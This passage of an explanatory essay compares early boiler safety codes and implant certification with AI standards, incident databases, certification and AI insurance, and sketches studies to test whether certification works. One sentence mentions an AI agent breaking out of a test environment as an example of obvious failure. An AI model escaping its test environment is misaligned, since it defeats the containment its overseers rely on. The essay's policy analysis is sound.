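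States and cities gradually made the code law. An independent inspector, often an insurance company's employee, had to examine a boiler during construction before the maker could stamp it. The engineers kept revising the code as they learned from failures and new materials.

Four things made this possible. An explosion was an obvious failure. Insurers and officials could tell whether the rules were working by counting explosions and deaths. Engineers could usually find the cause in the wreckage and change the code. Inspectors had the backing of the law or of an insurer with money at stake. The certification of PIP's implants lacked several of these. A ruptured implant may cause no symptoms at first, few countries kept good records of ruptures, and TÜV Rheinland got paid whether or not the implants were sound.

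The improvement can't all be attributed to the code, since there was no comparison group. Electric motors also replaced many factory steam engines, welded steel replaced riveted plates, and automatic controls made boilers easier to run safely. But the code probably made a meaningful difference, because it banned specific designs that had exploded.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Some AI failures are obvious to the developer, such as a driverless car hitting somebody or an agent breaking out of a test environment. Many others are hard to see. For example, when a hiring system rejects a qualified applicant, that person usually gets the same email as an unqualified one.

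AI incidents are also hard to count. Public databases depend heavily on news reports and company disclosures, so a rise in the number may only mean that journalists are paying more attention. The databases also lack figures for how often people use a system, which outsiders seldom know. Those figures matter because ten harmful errors are alarming in 1,000 uses but much less so in a billion. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents should improve the incident count for high-risk systems.

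Committees can revise AI standards after accidents, but more slowly than the technology changes. A boiler from 1915 was much like one from 1910, so the lessons of one explosion applied to existing boilers and new ones. An AI standard takes years to write, and developers may replace a model within months. The right lesson is also harder to learn from an AI accident, because engineers can find a crack in a steel plate but often can't say why a neural network made a particular mistake.

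Inspection has some legal backing in the EU, although many providers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own systems. AI insurance is at an early stage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines cover for AI agents with audits against its own standard, much as Hartford did for boilers. This could give an assessor a financial reason to be strict. But Hartford could base premiums on records of past explosions, while AI insurers have few comparable records.

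Nobody appears to have published a study comparing outcomes for certified and uncertified AI developers or systems. The certificates are still new, and certified companies differ from uncertified ones in size, customers and products, so it would be hard to match them for a fair comparison.

Such a study would have to be very large because incidents are rare. Suppose 10% of uncertified developers have a serious incident each year, and certification cuts this to 8%. Researchers would need to follow about 3,200 developers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

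A study of behaviour would be much easier. Researchers could buy 30 hiring systems from certified sellers and 30 from uncertified ones, run the same job applications through all of them, and compare their error rates for women and men. Employers could use the results to judge whether the certificate is a useful sign when choosing a system. The results wouldn't show whether certification had made the systems better, because better sellers may choose to certify.
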